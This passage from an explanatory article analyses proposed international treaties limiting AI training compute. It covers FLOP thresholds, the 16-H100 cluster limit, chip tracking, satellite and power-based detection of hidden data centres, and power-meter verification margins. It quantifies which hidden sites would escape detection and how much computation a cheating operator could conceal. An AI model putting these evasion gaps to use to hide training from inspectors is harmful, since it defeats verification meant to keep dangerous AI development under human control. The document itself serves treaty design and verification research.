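| Miotti and colleagues, licence thresholds | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 3.2 years |

These times assume that the speed limit applies to the hardware used for a single run and that the hardware never waits for data. In both Aguirre's and Miotti's proposals, the bans have the same ratios as the licence thresholds, so they give the same times.

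The order's two thresholds did almost nothing to back each other up. A company with a cluster just too small to report could have finished a reportable run in 12 days at top speed, or in about a month at 40 percent utilisation. This weakness mattered little in a reporting rule but would be serious in a ban. Miotti and Aguirre chose the same training threshold, but a dishonest developer would need ten times as long to reach it under Miotti's lower speed limits.

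### The Scher draft, part by part

Under the draft, the governments of the United States and China would form an Executive Council that could admit others. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

The training rules have three levels. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government responsible would have to report the run before it began and provide the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

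The ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would have outlawed some training that companies were already doing in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved. They point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty, for example, made navies scrap battleships.

The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP covers training after a model's main run. It also covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, which limits how far a developer can build on earlier work.

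The rules on chips support the rules on training. No one could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Governments would find existing clusters through compulsory reporting, sales records, power data, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

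New chips would go from the factory into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because chip production depends on so few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The parties would halt production at any factory they could not track.

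Finally, the draft restricts research on better algorithms. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, so the largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Its greater concern is sudden advances. The switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about 7.2-fold, which is equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and another such step might come with little warning.

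The next table shows what each part would still do if another failed.

| What fails | What remains | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| A developer lies about a run at a monitored site | Inspectors and checks on what the chips are doing | Computation that the checks miss |
| A small cluster goes unregistered | Tracking of chip sales, whistleblowers | As much training as that cluster can do |
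| New chips leak from the supply chain | The search for hidden clusters | A hidden stock that keeps growing |
| The search misses some existing chips | Tracking of new chips | A hidden stock that cannot grow |
| Banned research continues | The power to lower the thresholds, checks on training code | More capable models for the same computation |
| A party withdraws | Sanctions and stronger measures | Everything that the party's chips can do |

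Tracking new chips and searching for old ones are each much weaker without the other. If tracking works, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins; otherwise, inspectors have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

The training rules also give inspectors a way to check for banned research. Inspectors would compare the code for every monitored run with a list of permitted techniques, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of such research. This works only for runs that developers report, so it would miss a new algorithm used in a secret project.

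The draft is also meant to avoid two of the Iran deal's problems. One was the argument over whether a breach meant Iran wanted a bomb. Under the draft, the parties would assume that anybody who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. The other was that a fixed limit can lose its value as technology improves. The head of the technical body could change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the research rules immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

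Either the United States or China could veto that approval. Both would also have to agree to challenge inspections, which are visits to undeclared sites, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run. A serious dispute between the two governments could therefore freeze the limits, stop challenge inspections and block lawful training at the same time. Requiring both to consent makes the agreement acceptable to each, but it also means that most of the safeguards could fail for the same reason.

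Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting states keep their chips is another weakness of the draft. A state with 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours, or 10²⁶ in 12 days, if each chip did about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The other parties would have days of warning of a breakout, compared with the year that the JCPOA was meant to give them. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories instead, Scher and colleagues think a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They let states keep the chips to preserve the uses of existing AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

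### Sixteen chips for two years

The training ban and the cluster limit fit together better than any other two numbers in the draft. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has another version of the treaty and explains the choice of 16 chips. It assumes that the chips work in 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, which it calls "realistic but optimistic". For an H100, this is the same as full 16-bit speed, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. So for 16 chips

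T = 10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

which is two years. The table applies the same calculation to the draft's other training thresholds and to faster and slower assumptions.

| Threshold | 8-bit at full speed | 8-bit at half speed (the website's assumption) | 16-bit at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²², monitoring | 4 days | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10²³, ban on further training | 37 days | 73 days | 6 months |
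| 10²⁴, ban on training | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |

An owner of 16 unregistered H100s could break the monitoring rule in a week. According to the website, this is acceptable because training on that scale is low-risk. Breaking the ban would take too long to be practical for most people, so the cluster limit is a good backup for the ban.

The cluster limit is a much weaker backup for the limit on further training. An unregistered cluster could add 10²³ FLOP to an existing model in 73 days. That is only about 3 percent of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, but Heim and Koessler reported that modest amounts of later training can improve a model as much as a several-fold increase in the original computation. To extend the 73 days to two years, the parties would have to lower the cluster limit to one or two chips, which would bring many researchers and small companies under the treaty.

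The cluster limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. The definition counts chips in different machines as one cluster if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find more and smaller sites. *Article II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that 16 is twice the level the book called clearly safe, and the commentary says the parties might have to go down to eight.

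The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A run in 8-bit arithmetic therefore counts at its full number of operations, even though they are simpler, while one in 32-bit arithmetic counts for more than its number of operations. For hardware, the draft multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, which makes chips designed for different formats easier to compare.

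### A second unit in the cluster definition

The website's version of the treaty defines a covered cluster by computing speed alone. The later text by Scher and colleagues adds memory and covers any cluster with either more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, which is the memory of 16 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

Their commentary still describes speed as a chip's most relevant property and memory as less important overall. They added the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training. Rahman, also at MIRI, found that cluster limits based only on computing speed leave room for such training, and argues that a memory threshold would make it much harder to carry out and easier to detect.

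A cluster's speed determines how quickly it can train a model, and its memory determines how large a model it can hold. A cluster is covered if it exceeds either threshold, so setting one too high does not exempt hardware that exceeds the other. The two tests are only partly independent because both require inspectors to know which chips a site contains, and neither helps with a site that nobody has found.

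The interwar navies added their second cruiser limit only after they had built many of the ships. The people drafting the AI treaty found the gap before any government had signed, by modelling how a developer might behave. A definition is easier to change in a draft than after signature, when the owners of newly covered clusters would have reason to object.

### How small a site outsiders can find

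Inspectors enforcing a limit of 16 chips have to be able to find the clusters that exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding existing hidden chips. They expect finding hidden chips to become unmanageable first as the size of a dangerous cluster shrinks.

They estimate that outsiders can mostly detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove the same amount of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water chillers, although the computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a small building stands out in a satellite image.

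The cooling equipment for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records. In a 2023 study, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about as much power as a 100-chip site.

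The evidence for the 10,000 figure is limited. It comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure rests on a single analysis using public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they also say that nobody can entirely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is working to conceal it.

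The next table combines detection with training time, using the website's assumption about speed. The 10²⁶ FLOP column shows how long the site would need to train a model at a hundred times the draft's limit.

| Hidden site (H100s) | Chance of detection from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 12 days | 3.2 years |
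| 10,000 | Good, unless the state hides it | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | High, and difficult to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |

Searching for hidden sites does little to enforce the draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders would probably miss a site of 1,000 chips, which could exceed that limit in less than two weeks. The same site would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the search protects well against much larger runs. The best argument for setting the ban far below the level the parties fear is that the gap gives inspectors time to hear from a whistleblower or notice a missing shipment. If the computation needed to train an equivalent model falls threefold each year, however, the site could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in about four months by the end of the second year.

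Investigators can use sales records to find some of the chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal its location, but inspectors can ask the owner.

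The draft's website calls a site of 10,000 chips "likely also relatively easy" to find, one of 1,000 uncertain and one below 100 possibly quite difficult. It suggests that the parties could begin with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, move to those above 10,000 in the next 30, and work downwards as their inspectors gained experience. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took a similar approach, leaving out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Starting with the largest sites would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters. The need to find chips quickly therefore conflicts with the need to find them reliably, and adding further thresholds does not resolve this.

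### Checks inside a monitored site

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for this in a 2025 report on international AI agreements. The methods include security features inside the chips, separate devices that monitor them, inspectors, and whistleblowers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the report also covers cryptographic proof that a training run happened as declared, and rerunning a sample of the declared work.

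These methods complement each other because they rely on different things. Tampering with a chip's security features would not affect a meter on the power cable, and tampering with either would not stop an engineer from talking to inspectors. Satellites need no permission from the state. But most of the methods depend on access to the site, so if a state expelled the inspectors, the other parties would lose the meters, the cameras and the rerun work at once. According to the draft's website, chip features that could resist a capable state are expected to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, the draft relies on inspectors with continuous access.

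If the checks disagreed or the inspectors remained unsure, the parties could turn the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback for any monitored facility, since a site without power cannot train anything. This crude measure would also stop all lawful work there. The main benefit of better checks would be fewer shutdowns, which would make the agreement easier to accept.

Metering a site's electricity is one of the simplest cross-checks. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity a site consumes limits the computation it can have done. A meter outside the chips also does not rely on software that the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how tight the limit on computation is when the operator is trying to cheat.

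The answer depends on how much the energy per operation varies. In their tests on one NVIDIA A100 chip, the most expensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest, mainly because of the number format. Inspectors who see only the total therefore cannot convert it into an exact number of operations. The paper expresses the uncertainty as β:

β = (largest hidden computation that the meter reading cannot exclude) / (most computation the machine could do in that time in the declared number format)

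A β of zero would mean that the meter ruled out any hidden work. β can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format than the declared work.

| Situation | β |
|---|---|
| Power meter, with the format of the declared work confirmed | 1.16 at worst |
| The same, if hidden work has to use the declared format | 0.66 at worst |
| Amount that one test schedule could hide | At least 0.41 |
| Power meter plus the fullest set of extra restrictions | 0.059 at worst |

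The 1.16 figure is an upper bound, reached only if everything favours the cheat at once. The test schedule shows that much of it is achievable. Even at the lower figure, more than a third of the machine's capacity would be unaccounted for, so a power meter alone cannot enforce a training limit.

With the extra restrictions, the margin shrinks to about 6 percent. Inspectors would rerun the declared work under the conditions they had observed to work out how much energy it should have used. The meter and the rerun are each much less informative without the other. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which the meter cannot confirm.

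A 6% margin is still large for a big data centre. In a year, 10,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the best margin measured on the A100 also held for H100s, the meter could miss up to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the draft's ban limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The possible error would fall below that limit only at sites with fewer than about 540 chips. The margin for a full data centre could differ considerably, because Kimpson and colleagues tested a single chip, could not fix its clock speed, and used its built-in energy counter instead of an external meter.

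The meter would be more useful for catching a large lie. A site that was declared idle but was training a model on all its chips would use far more electricity than an idle site should. Meters could also help inspectors decide where to spend their time, since a reading too high for the declared work would justify rerunning more of that work.
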